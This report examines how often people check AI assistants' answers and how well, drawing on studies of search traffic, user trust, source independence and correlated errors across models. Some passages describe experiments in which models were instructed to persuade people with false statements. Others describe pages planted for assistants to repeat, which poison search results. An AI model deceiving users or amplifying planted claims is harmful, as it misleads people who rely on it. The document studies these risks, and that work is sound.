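News sites, health sites and other publishers depend on search engines to send them readers. PPC Land reports that 68% of US searches ended without a click in early 2026. That figure includes many searches that never needed a click, such as those for the weather or a football score, and others that people abandoned or rephrased, so it doesn't measure how many visitors publishers lost to AI.

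The best evidence on AI's role in the decline comes from a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When AI Overviews appeared, they cut clicks to ordinary search results by 39.8%, and participants didn't rate their experience any better with them. The marketing company Ahrefs reports a larger fall of 58% for top-ranking pages, but this is a correlation, and searches that trigger an overview may differ from those that don't. Google says the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Even if that is true, longer visits by some people don't make up for others never opening a page to check the overview.

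The experiment's 39.8% loss is hard to reconcile with Wikipedia's 5%. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on about half of searches, so the experiment would suggest an overall loss of around 20%. Wikipedia may be less vulnerable than other sites, or the researchers who measured its loss may have studied periods when overviews were less common.

Publishers' own losses vary widely. PPC Land gives these examples:

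- Publishers in the advertising company Teads' network saw page views fall by 10% to 15% in the third quarter of 2025.
- Some in the network of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent sites, lost as much as 60% of their search traffic.
- A relocation guide for Berlin lost 75% of its traffic.
- Bauer Media Group announced in April 2026 that it would close its German digital subsidiary that September, with the loss of 160 jobs. It cited fewer clicks because of AI Overviews as one of three pressures.

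The worst cases attract the most attention, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss. Index Exchange, an advertising marketplace, recorded fewer opportunities to show ads at 69% of its publishers during 2025, with an average decline of 14%. Health and education sites had the sharpest declines, while news publishers were largely unaffected. The sites people use to check medical answers may therefore have less money to keep pages up to date. But nobody has shown that those pages have become less accurate, and well-funded sites can also publish bad advice.

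### Closures, dead links and blocked archives

When a source closes, people can no longer check anything on it. Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, shut down after 21 years, and PPC Land blames AI Overviews. In February 2026 the CIA stopped publishing *The World Factbook*, a free guide to the world's countries that students and journalists had used for decades. Because the CIA is a government agency, its decision may have been unrelated to any fall in clicks from search.

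Individual pages disappear far more often than whole sites. In 2024 Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later, and that 54% of Wikipedia articles had at least one dead link among their references. A reader who doubts a claim can't follow a dead link to the evidence. If the link to the FDA's 2006 paper broke, for example, the encyclopedia's advice on ibuprofen would still be accurate but much harder to verify.

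Web archives can repair some of this damage. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves copies of pages that readers can open when the originals are gone. But Reddit restricted the archive's access in August 2025, and some news publishers, including the New York Times, have blocked its crawlers, partly because they fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the archive. Readers lose nothing while the original pages are online, but if a publisher later deletes or rewrites an article, there may be no copy of the original version.

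### Indicators for each kind of source

Testers should grade the same sample of old pages in every round, add new topics each time, and report the three columns separately.

| Source | Use | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | Page views, and questions per complete month including deleted ones | Share of questions about recent products that have a public answer | Share of sampled answers that specialists mark correct, including old answers that are now out of date |
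| Wikipedia and other reference works | Human page views after removing bots | Time until articles include an important change, such as a new drug warning | Errors per 100 statements in a fixed sample of articles |
| News and other publishers | Visits from search engines, and clicks per search | Subjects with a regular reporter or editor, and pages updated in the past year | Errors per 100 statements in sampled articles, and how many the publisher corrects |
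| Cited pages and archives | Readers who open references | Share of cited pages that still open or have an archived copy | Share of cited pages that still support the claim |

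## Measuring how often people check and how well

Traffic figures can't show how many of a site's visitors came to check an assistant's answer. Researchers have instead asked people how often they check, recorded what they click, and given them wrong answers to see whether they notice. The surveys and click records help estimate the check rate, c. The experiments help estimate the catch rate, d, and the false-alarm rate, f, but most of them give participants nothing to check the answers against.

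### What people say they do

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 4% of people across 27 markets say they always or often click from chatbots to original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These are shares of all respondents, only 9% of whom use chatbots for news, so they don't show that chatbot users click about a fifth as often as people who search. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author, says in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that this low use largely explains the gap.

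Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through. The figure ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. To compare chatbot users with searchers, we would also need the 19% figure recalculated as a share of people who use search for news.

The 42% is a share of people, not of answers, so it also can't be used as the check rate c. The survey is consistent with overall click rates of both 35% and 17%. The rate is 35% if those who click "always or often" do so for 70% of answers and everyone else does so for 10%. It is 17% if the first group clicks for 40% of answers and everyone else never clicks.

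People also click links for reasons other than checking. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51% say they want more detail. They are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source, so a click from a chatbot is probably a better sign of checking than a click from a search page. But someone can check an answer without clicking its links, for example by going straight to the NHS website.

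The polling company Ipsos asked a representative sample of people in the UK what they would do after reading an AI answer. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Ipsos did the study for the AOP, which represents online publishers, who have an interest in showing that AI keeps readers away from their sites. Not all the results support that argument, since people were most willing to click in AI Mode, where AI replaces the ordinary results page.

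About a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month said they finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves concludes that habitual use makes people stop at the answer, but the difference could also arise because people who are easily satisfied by AI answers use AI Mode more often. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to tell these explanations apart.

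Pyae (2026) found a much higher figure in *Verification Without Distrust*, a survey of 153 people, nearly all frequent chatbot users. Two-thirds (67.3%) agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The statement covers only information people act on, which probably raises the figure. It also leaves "double-check" undefined, so someone who asks the chatbot whether it is sure could honestly agree. Most respondents were students, recruited through technology-oriented online communities.

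### What people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. They made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, of which 12,593, or 18%, produced an AI summary, according to Thubron's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of visits.

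Pew's comparison is only a correlation, unlike the randomized experiment that found a 39.8% fall in clicks. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, who ran that experiment, write in ProMarket that AI Overviews also raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. They tested Google's claim that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, too. People who clicked through from a page with an overview stayed on the site no longer than others and were just as likely to leave immediately, so the overviews don't seem to have filtered out the casual clicks and left the careful ones.

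| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | All respondents who say they always or often click from chatbots to news sources | 4% |
| Press Gazette, on the same survey | Users of chatbots for news who say so | 42% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they would click at least one link | 26% |
| Reeves | People who say they would click a link on a Google page with an AI Overview | 34% |
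| Pyae | Frequent chatbot users who say they double-check before acting | 67.3% |
| Slashdot, on Pew's data | Google visits with an AI summary in which people clicked an ordinary result | 8% |
| Slashdot, on Pew's data | The same visits, clicks on a source in the summary | 1% |

In the UK survey, 34% of people said they would click a link on a Google page with an AI summary, but Americans clicked one in at most 9% of visits to such pages. The two studies differ in country, year and wording, so we can't attribute the whole gap to exaggeration. Still, a survey question draws people's attention to the links, and most people would rather describe themselves as careful, so the browsing data are better evidence of how often people click.

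They are weaker evidence of how often people check. Someone may read the snippets under the summary, see that they agree with it, and leave without clicking, or run another search that Pew would count as a separate visit. With these reservations, anyone who needs a value of c for AI Overviews should probably start from 10% or less, so the 40% in our earlier examples was generous. If people check 9% of answers and catch 80% of the mistakes in them, checking removes only about 7% of all mistakes.

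That could be too pessimistic if people are good at choosing which answers to check, because the formula depends on the share of wrong answers they check. Pyae asked which kinds of output people always verify. The most common answer was factual content (68.0%), followed by numbers (51.6%), work-related output (47.7%) and creative ideas (36.6%). People apparently choose what to check partly by the kind of output. This helps if the assistant makes more mistakes in the kinds they check most, but it doesn't help them find the wrong fact in a list of ten.

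### Noticing a mistake without looking anything up

People who never open a source may still reject an answer that seems wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. They used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could choose whether to consult an AI chatbot. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence.

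In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If we use these as the catch rate and false-alarm rate, a person's own judgment reduces error only when the assistant is less than about 73% accurate. Someone who second-guessed a 95% accurate assistant at these rates would be wrong on about 11% of questions instead of 5%. These estimates slightly overstate the benefit of participants' judgment, because some who rejected a wrong answer replaced it with another wrong answer.

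Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender". Deferring can be sensible if the system is better than the user, even though the term sounds like a criticism. Shaw says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that using AI isn't irrational and can improve judgment in many settings.

The experiment's results support this. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. It was wrong about half the time, so they averaged about 51%, which was still better than the participants without it. If people had behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, having the chatbot would have helped as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. This threshold is so low partly because many people would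 have chosen the tempting wrong answer on their own.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and participants who got more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Users who check only when they feel unsure may therefore check less often once they have an assistant, whether or not it is reliable.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

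| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy below which second-guessing helps | 62% | 84% |

The people with incentives and feedback rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. On the signal-detection scale from the earlier calculation, where we assumed an ability of 2, we estimate from these figures that ability rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2. Shaw and Nave gave participants the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Even with both, participants followed most of the wrong answers.

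Hurrying has the opposite effect. With 30 seconds per puzzle in the second experiment, participants followed 67.4% of the right answers and 72.3% of the wrong ones, showing no sign of telling them apart. Participants who ran out of time were marked wrong, which may partly explain the low figure for right answers.

All of this concerns logic puzzles, which people can in principle solve by reasoning. Reasoning alone can't settle a factual question such as whether ibuprofen blocks aspirin, so we expect unaided judgment to catch fewer mistakes on factual questions, except where the answer contradicts something the person already knows.

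People may also overrate their ability to verify an answer. In the small pilot study by Hümmer and colleagues, participants' confidence that their answer to the hardest problem was correct exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They were 13.8 points less confident that they could prove it, so they seem to have had some sense that they couldn't fully check the answer. But even their confidence in a proof was about 21 points above their accuracy.

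### Learning how far to trust an assistant

A person who can't judge single answers might still learn from experience that an assistant is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

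Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. The "unsure" columns come from two experiments in which the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had been unsure about. The "sure" columns come from a third experiment, in which it was about the correct answer they had been most sure of.

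| Model's first four answers | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure, feedback | Sure, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, people relied much less on the bad model, but when they were unsure of their own answer, they still followed it 61% of the time after seeing it fail four times.

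The fifth piece of advice in that experiment was always wrong, so the 67% figure means that two-thirds of these participants gave up a correct answer because of an argument from a model with a perfect record. They had been about 95% sure of that answer on average. Their catch rate for the good model's mistakes was therefore 33%, compared with 62% for people who had no feedback. For the bad model, feedback raised the catch rate from 52% to 79%. Feedback therefore seems to help people catch a bad assistant's mistakes but make them more likely to miss the rare mistakes of a good one.

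It is hard to say they reasoned badly. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who is wrong that often when confident has good reason to listen to an advisor who has just been right four times out of four.

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisors with human ones, who were other participants assigned an answer to defend. When people disagreed with their advisor in the first conversation, before the advisor had any track record, the AI persuaded them 83% of the time and the humans 50%. The researchers conclude that trust in AI models starts high and that people lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes.

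What people said about a model poorly predicted whether they followed its advice. Participants who had feedback rated the bad model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still took its advice 61% of the time. In one experiment, participants noticed even without feedback that the good model made fewer mistakes than the bad one, but they followed both equally. A survey showing that people distrust AI answers therefore doesn't show that they reject the wrong ones. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to talk out of an answer.

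Questioning the model helped people who already knew something. In the third experiment, when participants who received no feedback disagreed with the model during the first four conversations, they adopted 81% of the right answers it argued for and 48% of the wrong ones. Participants who saw only a one-line hint with the model's answer were no better at telling right from wrong. So follow-up questions can expose a mistake even though the same system answers them. But the benefit depended on people's confidence in their own answer, and people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% sure of their own answer, and about 1 point with people who were 50% sure.

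These conditions were harsh, since the researchers instructed the models to persuade, using false statements if necessary, while an ordinary assistant usually makes mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. Participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, nobody earned anything for being right, and the five conversations took place in one session. People might learn more over months of use, provided they find out when the assistant was wrong.

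Fallback sources are one way people find out whether an assistant was right. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the right answer. At home, someone who asks an assistant about ibuprofen and then reads the NHS page may learn that the assistant left out the interaction with aspirin, and may trust its next answer about medicines less. If those sources decline, people may lose both the correction and what it taught them about the assistant's reliability. This is an inference, because Jones and colleagues did not vary the quality of outside sources. They also note that real feedback may be indirect and come from sources people can't fully trust.

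A rough calculation suggests how quickly people could stop learning from an assistant's mistakes. Suppose someone asks ten questions a week of an assistant that stays 95% accurate, checks 40% of the answers and catches 80% of the mistakes in those. They discover a mistake about once every six weeks. If their catch rate falls to 40%, they discover one about every 12 weeks, and the assistant seems twice as reliable even though its accuracy hasn't changed. If they respond by checking only 10% of answers, they discover one about once a year.

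The loss would do more harm in some cases than others. A programmer doesn't need a forum to find out that code won't run, and someone who follows bad directions finds out by getting lost. The danger is greatest when a wrong answer has no noticeable effect, as when a person takes ibuprofen too soon after aspirin and feels no different.

### When people do look it up

Participants in these experiments had little chance to use other sources. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use any, and excluded the few who admitted doing so. Evidence on search has to come from research on news. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Nature, 2023), Aslett and colleagues asked people to judge whether news articles were true, and encouraged some of them to search online first. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false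 articles.

Our formula doesn't account for this result because it assumes that people accept every answer they don't check, so a search that fails to expose a mistake does no harm. But people may be undecided when they start. If someone would have ignored a wrong answer but believes it after searching and finding a page that repeats it, the check has caused an error. To include this, we would have to count the wrong answers that people believe only because they checked.

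Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record the search results some participants saw. They found that searching raised belief in false articles mainly among people whose searches returned lower-quality information. They attribute this to "data voids", topics where search engines find little reliable material and the existing pages support the false story. Searching also raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources, but its effect on true articles from mainstream outlets was inconsistent.

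A question about a drug approved last month or a software update released last week is more likely to fall into such a void than one about aspirin and ibuprofen, on which health agencies have published advice for years. If reliable sources stop covering new subjects, as Stack Overflow largely has, voids should become more common, and searching could start to do harm on the questions where people most need a second source. The experiments don't test this prediction. They also predate AI Overviews, so participants judged ordinary results, while someone who searches today may see another AI answer first.

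A fairly simple experiment could measure all three rates at once. Researchers could ask an assistant questions that matter to the participants, show them the answers, including a known number of wrong answers, and let them use the web as they normally would. The researchers would record which answers people look up and what they end up believing. Some participants should have no web access, so that researchers can separate the mistakes people catch by searching from those they would have noticed anyway. The share of wrong answers should also be realistic, because people have more reason to stay alert when half the answers are wrong, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, than when one in twenty is.

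### Whether people keep checking a reliable system

Engineers faced this problem in factories and cockpits long before chatbots existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge points out that automating a process leaves the operator to watch for rare failures. People do this badly, because even motivated people can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. Operators also get little practice at the task, so they may do it poorly when they have to take over. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

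Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, described the same problem in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of decades of later research. She wrote that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to take control when it fails. Users of a very accurate assistant might likewise open as many sources as before but only skim them, expecting them to agree with its answers.

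The comparison has limits. A pilot may have seconds to notice a fault, while someone asking about aspirin at home can take an hour to check the answer. But that person lacks the pilot's training, colleagues and duty to monitor the system.

Pyae found a correlation of only 0.01 between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), although the research above would lead us to expect people who trust a chatbot more to check it less. Pyae concludes that checking can be a routine that people follow whether or not they distrust the system. If so, people may keep checking an assistant as they come to trust it more, and would be less likely to stop suddenly, as they do in our earlier model, where users weigh the effort of each check.

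The survey is stronger evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, which is in the expected direction but could still be due to chance. A correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. In the Ipsos study, about a third of people saw no need to click if they completely trusted the cited source, and about a third saw no need if they completely distrusted it. If chatbot users with moderate trust check the most, checking would rise and then fall as trust increases, and the correlation could be near zero.

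Pyae also relied on people's own reports of their habits, collected at a single point in time. Click records suggest that people can greatly overstate how much they check. A checking habit that formed when chatbots made obvious mistakes may also fade as the mistakes become rarer and harder to spot.

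## Testing whether a check is independent of the assistant

Someone who checks an assistant's answer and finds three pages that agree with it will probably feel surer of the answer. They have good reason to be surer only if some of those pages would have disagreed if the assistant had been wrong.

### When agreement adds nothing

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Similarly, a rumor becomes no more credible when more people repeat it, if they all accepted it uncritically.

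Goldman explains that once one source has made a claim, a second source's agreement supports it only if that agreement is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower's agreement adds no support because they would agree either way. The same is true of someone who copies the first source only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as they are equally likely to copy its true claims and its false ones.

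Suppose an assistant gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and someone checks all 1,000 against a source that never contradicts a right answer. Suppose also that the check catches 80% of the mistakes that the source doesn't repeat.

| Share of the assistant's errors the source repeats | Mistakes exposed, of 50 | Catch rate | Chance that an answer is wrong if the source doesn't contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
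| None | 40 | 0.8 | 1.0% |
| Half | 20 | 0.4 | 3.1% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |

In the second row, the source repeats 25 of the 50 mistakes and exposes 80% of the other 25. People who don't know about the repeated mistakes will think a checked answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, when the real chance is 3%.

Goldman describes two ways for a second source to be at least partly independent. It can reach its view by a separate route, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or it can start from the first source's view and examine it critically. A pharmacist who reads an assistant's advice about aspirin and then looks for exceptions, such as coated tablets, is partly independent of the assistant. Goldman adds that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group whose views depend on a few leaders.

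Other philosophers dispute parts of this. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Lackey points out that people who copy an answer may first have judged whether its author was reliable, so their agreement seems to count for something. Barnett answers this objection in *Belief Dependence* by arguing that their favorable judgment of the author is what counts. If we already know that an encyclopedia's editors consider the FDA reliable, we learn nothing more about how often to take ibuprofen when their article repeats the FDA's intervals.

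Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent without any copying. In one example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that everyone applies correctly. If they all call a chicken male, the chance that it is male is still 90%, because anyone who knew one person's verdict could have predicted the rest. Two AI models that learned from similar text may give dependent answers in the same way, even if neither saw the other's output.

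### Sources that lead back to an AI

An assistant and a fallback source often share an error because both took it from the same page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions each about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of all citations, so someone who checks these answers on Wikipedia will sometimes reread the assistant's source. About 9% of all responses, and 12% of responses to health questions, cited nothing, so users couldn't tell whether a page they checked was also the answer's source.

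Errors can also travel from an assistant to the web. If someone publishes an assistant's wrong answer on a blog, the next person who checks that answer may find the blog and take it as confirmation. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) use the term "epistemic recursion" for the wider loop in which AI systems use AI-written pages to produce more content. They propose that pages carry a verifiable record of where their content came from and how closely a human supervised it. They argue that the loop is a threat, but they don't measure how often it spreads mistakes.

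Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often assistants cite AI-written pages. They extracted the text of 19,154 cited pages, and the detector Pangram classed about 16% of them as AI-written. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

The detector probably missed some AI-written pages. It made no mistakes on a test set of 200 human and 200 AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. If all those articles were AI-written, and the detector missed the same share of the AI-written pages among the cited sources, the true figure would be about 23%. The researchers also couldn't extract text from 27% of the cited sources, many of which were PDFs, images or videos.

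We can't use the 16% as an estimate of *s*, the share of an assistant's errors that a source repeats. Allaham and Diakopoulos stress that AI-written pages aren't necessarily false, and they didn't grade the pages for accuracy. Nor were the pages necessarily copied from an assistant. Many of the flagged pages on government sites came from PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, where some authors may have used AI only to improve their English. But the detector also flagged 28 cited pages from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that "Accuracy is hard". Anyone who opened one of those links to check an assistant was reading another AI system's answer.

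### When rewritten pages fill the results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, describe two stages in which AI-written pages could undermine search. In the first, well-written AI pages dominate the results and crowd out other sources. In the second, low-quality or deliberately misleading pages also enter the results.

To simulate the first stage, the researchers took 1,000 real search questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. An AI model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 new articles per question, each combining material from some of those pages. The researchers added one article at a time until AI-written articles made up two-thirds of the pool. For the second stage, they repeated the process with articles that the model had written from scratch and then altered by replacing facts with plausible but wrong ones.

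They also compared two ways of ranking the pages. One, called BM25, mainly matches words and needs little enough computation to run on a large scale. The other uses a language model to judge which pages are most relevant. A model then answered each question from the top ten results.

| | Original pages only | After adding rewritten pages | After adding misleading pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of the pool | 0% | 67% | 67% |
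| Added pages' share of the top ten, word matching | 0% | 81% | 19% |
| Added pages' share of the top ten, language model | 0% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Correct answers, word matching | 68.2% | 67.7% | 65.6% |
| Correct answers, language model | 68.4% | 70.2% | 67.9% |

The rewritten pages came to fill most of the results, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before. That is less surprising given that 67% of the rewritten pages were correct, compared with 52% of the originals. Both ranking methods also favored the rewritten pages, which filled 68% of the top ten with word matching and 76% with the language model when they made up half the pool.

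Yu and colleagues conclude from the share of AI-written pages that the diversity of sources collapsed. They didn't count the different answers in the results, but the inference is reasonable because every rewritten page drew on the same ten originals. Someone who opened all ten top results would mostly have read new mixtures of pages that the assistant had also used. A developer who tracked only the assistant's accuracy would not have noticed if people's checks were exposing far fewer of its mistakes.

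The results may exaggerate what would happen on the real web. The same small model wrote the pages, ranked them in one of the two methods, and answered the questions, so it may have favored its own style. Two-thirds is also well above current estimates of how much of the web is AI-written.

### Claims planted for assistants to repeat

Some people publish false or slanted claims in the hope that assistants will repeat them. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that use AI to write lists of the "best" products and put their own first. If an assistant repeats a planted claim, someone who checks it with a search engine may find the original page or copies of it, which can look like independent confirmation.

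Yu and colleagues' findings on misleading pages give some idea of how well this works. With word matching, these pages made up 19% of the top ten results when they were two-thirds of the pool, and 24% when they were half of it. The language model kept almost all of them out. The answering model rarely used those that did reach the top ten, and they made up at most 0.5% of its citations.

The share of correct answers fell by 2.6 percentage points with word matching, but much of that could be chance. With the language model, the share still varied between 66.6% and 69.0% over the experiment, even though almost no misleading pages reached the results.

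In this experiment, a person who scrolled through the word-matched results would have seen planted pages far more often than the assistant cited them. If real search engines behave similarly, planted pages might do more harm by leading people to drop a correct answer than by causing the assistant and the source to give the same wrong one. They would then raise the false-alarm rate rather than the shared-error fraction.

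But Yu and colleagues' set-up made planted claims fairly easy to resist. Each question had ten ordinary pages competing with the misleading ones, whereas a question about an obscure company or a new product may have none. The researchers also assumed that the misleading pages were optimized generically, not by an expert who keeps adjusting them until they rank well. A single satirical post can be enough to mislead an assistant when nothing else answers the question, as happened when Google's AI Overview declared the result of a boxing match before it took place.

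### Asking a second assistant

People who doubt one assistant can easily ask another, but different models often make the same mistakes, even when the second hasn't seen the first one's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

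Comparing agreement with random choice is a weak test, because question writers include tempting wrong options that people choose too. But the reason two assistants give the same wrong answer makes no difference to the person checking. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure on legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

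These figures leave out the cases in which one model is wrong and the other is right, so they don't tell us how many mistakes a second assistant would expose. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that does. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

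p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first assistant accepts 5% of false claims and the second accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, so the second catches 90% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept 2.1%, and the second catches 57%. A source that copied 36% of the first assistant's errors and independently accepted 10% of the rest would catch the same share.

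A second assistant's disagreement also doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In this example, the first assistant alone is wrong on 2.9% of the false claims and the second alone on 7.9%, so the first is right in about three out of four disagreements. Someone who always switched to the second assistant's answer would do worse than someone who never asked it. When the two disagree, it is sensible to look for a third source.

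Choosing an assistant from a different company may help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared slightly more errors than models from different companies, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same one. Gorbett and colleagues compared models within and across families using readings of their internal states. With one reading method, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy mattered at least as much as who made it.

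Better models may not fix this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *HalluScore* (2026) instead reports that errors were more distinctive in stronger models such as GPT-5, though this may be partly because those models made fewer errors.

Errors do not cancel out if people ask many assistants. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent models would almost never all be wrong together. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these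 mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen had predicted 2.3% from the correlations between pairs of models, so comparing assistants two at a time understates how often they all fail together. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, which are closer to how people normally use assistants, all the models failed on 12.7%. Users might still notice some of these failures, because models that are all wrong may give different answers, and a user who sees them disagree has reason to look further.

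A lone dissenting answer can be more useful than the majority. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Consensus can help when models fail on different questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) proposes using it to choose among answers, but in that paper's analysis, too, the benefit depends on how different the models' errors are.

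Asking the same assistant again is a weaker check still. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), researchers generated three more answers to each question. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed hard science questions that an older model, GPT-4.1, had answered 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all questions.

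How many errors two models share also depends on the kind of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines references to nonexistent items in code that AI models wrote in the programming language Rust. On average, 44% of the modules invented by either model in a pair were invented by both, compared with 16% of other invented items. If both models invent equally many items of each kind, the second repeats about 61% of the first one's invented modules but only about 28% of its other inventions. A single value of *s* for a pair of assistants would hide this difference.

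### How to test a source

A person with one question can start by tracing each source to its origin. Suppose an assistant advises taking ibuprofen at least 30 minutes after aspirin, and a search finds five pages that give the same advice. Three cite the FDA's 2006 paper, a fourth links to one of those three, and the fifth cites no source. Four of the pages share one origin and the fifth's is unknown, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five separate findings.

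When a page has no citations, an unusual detail can reveal where it came from. If two pages both give the HealthTap thread's mistaken advice to wait four hours after ibuprofen, they probably have a common source. Dates can rule out copying in only one direction. A HealthTap answer from 2014 can't have come from ChatGPT, but ChatGPT may have learned from it.

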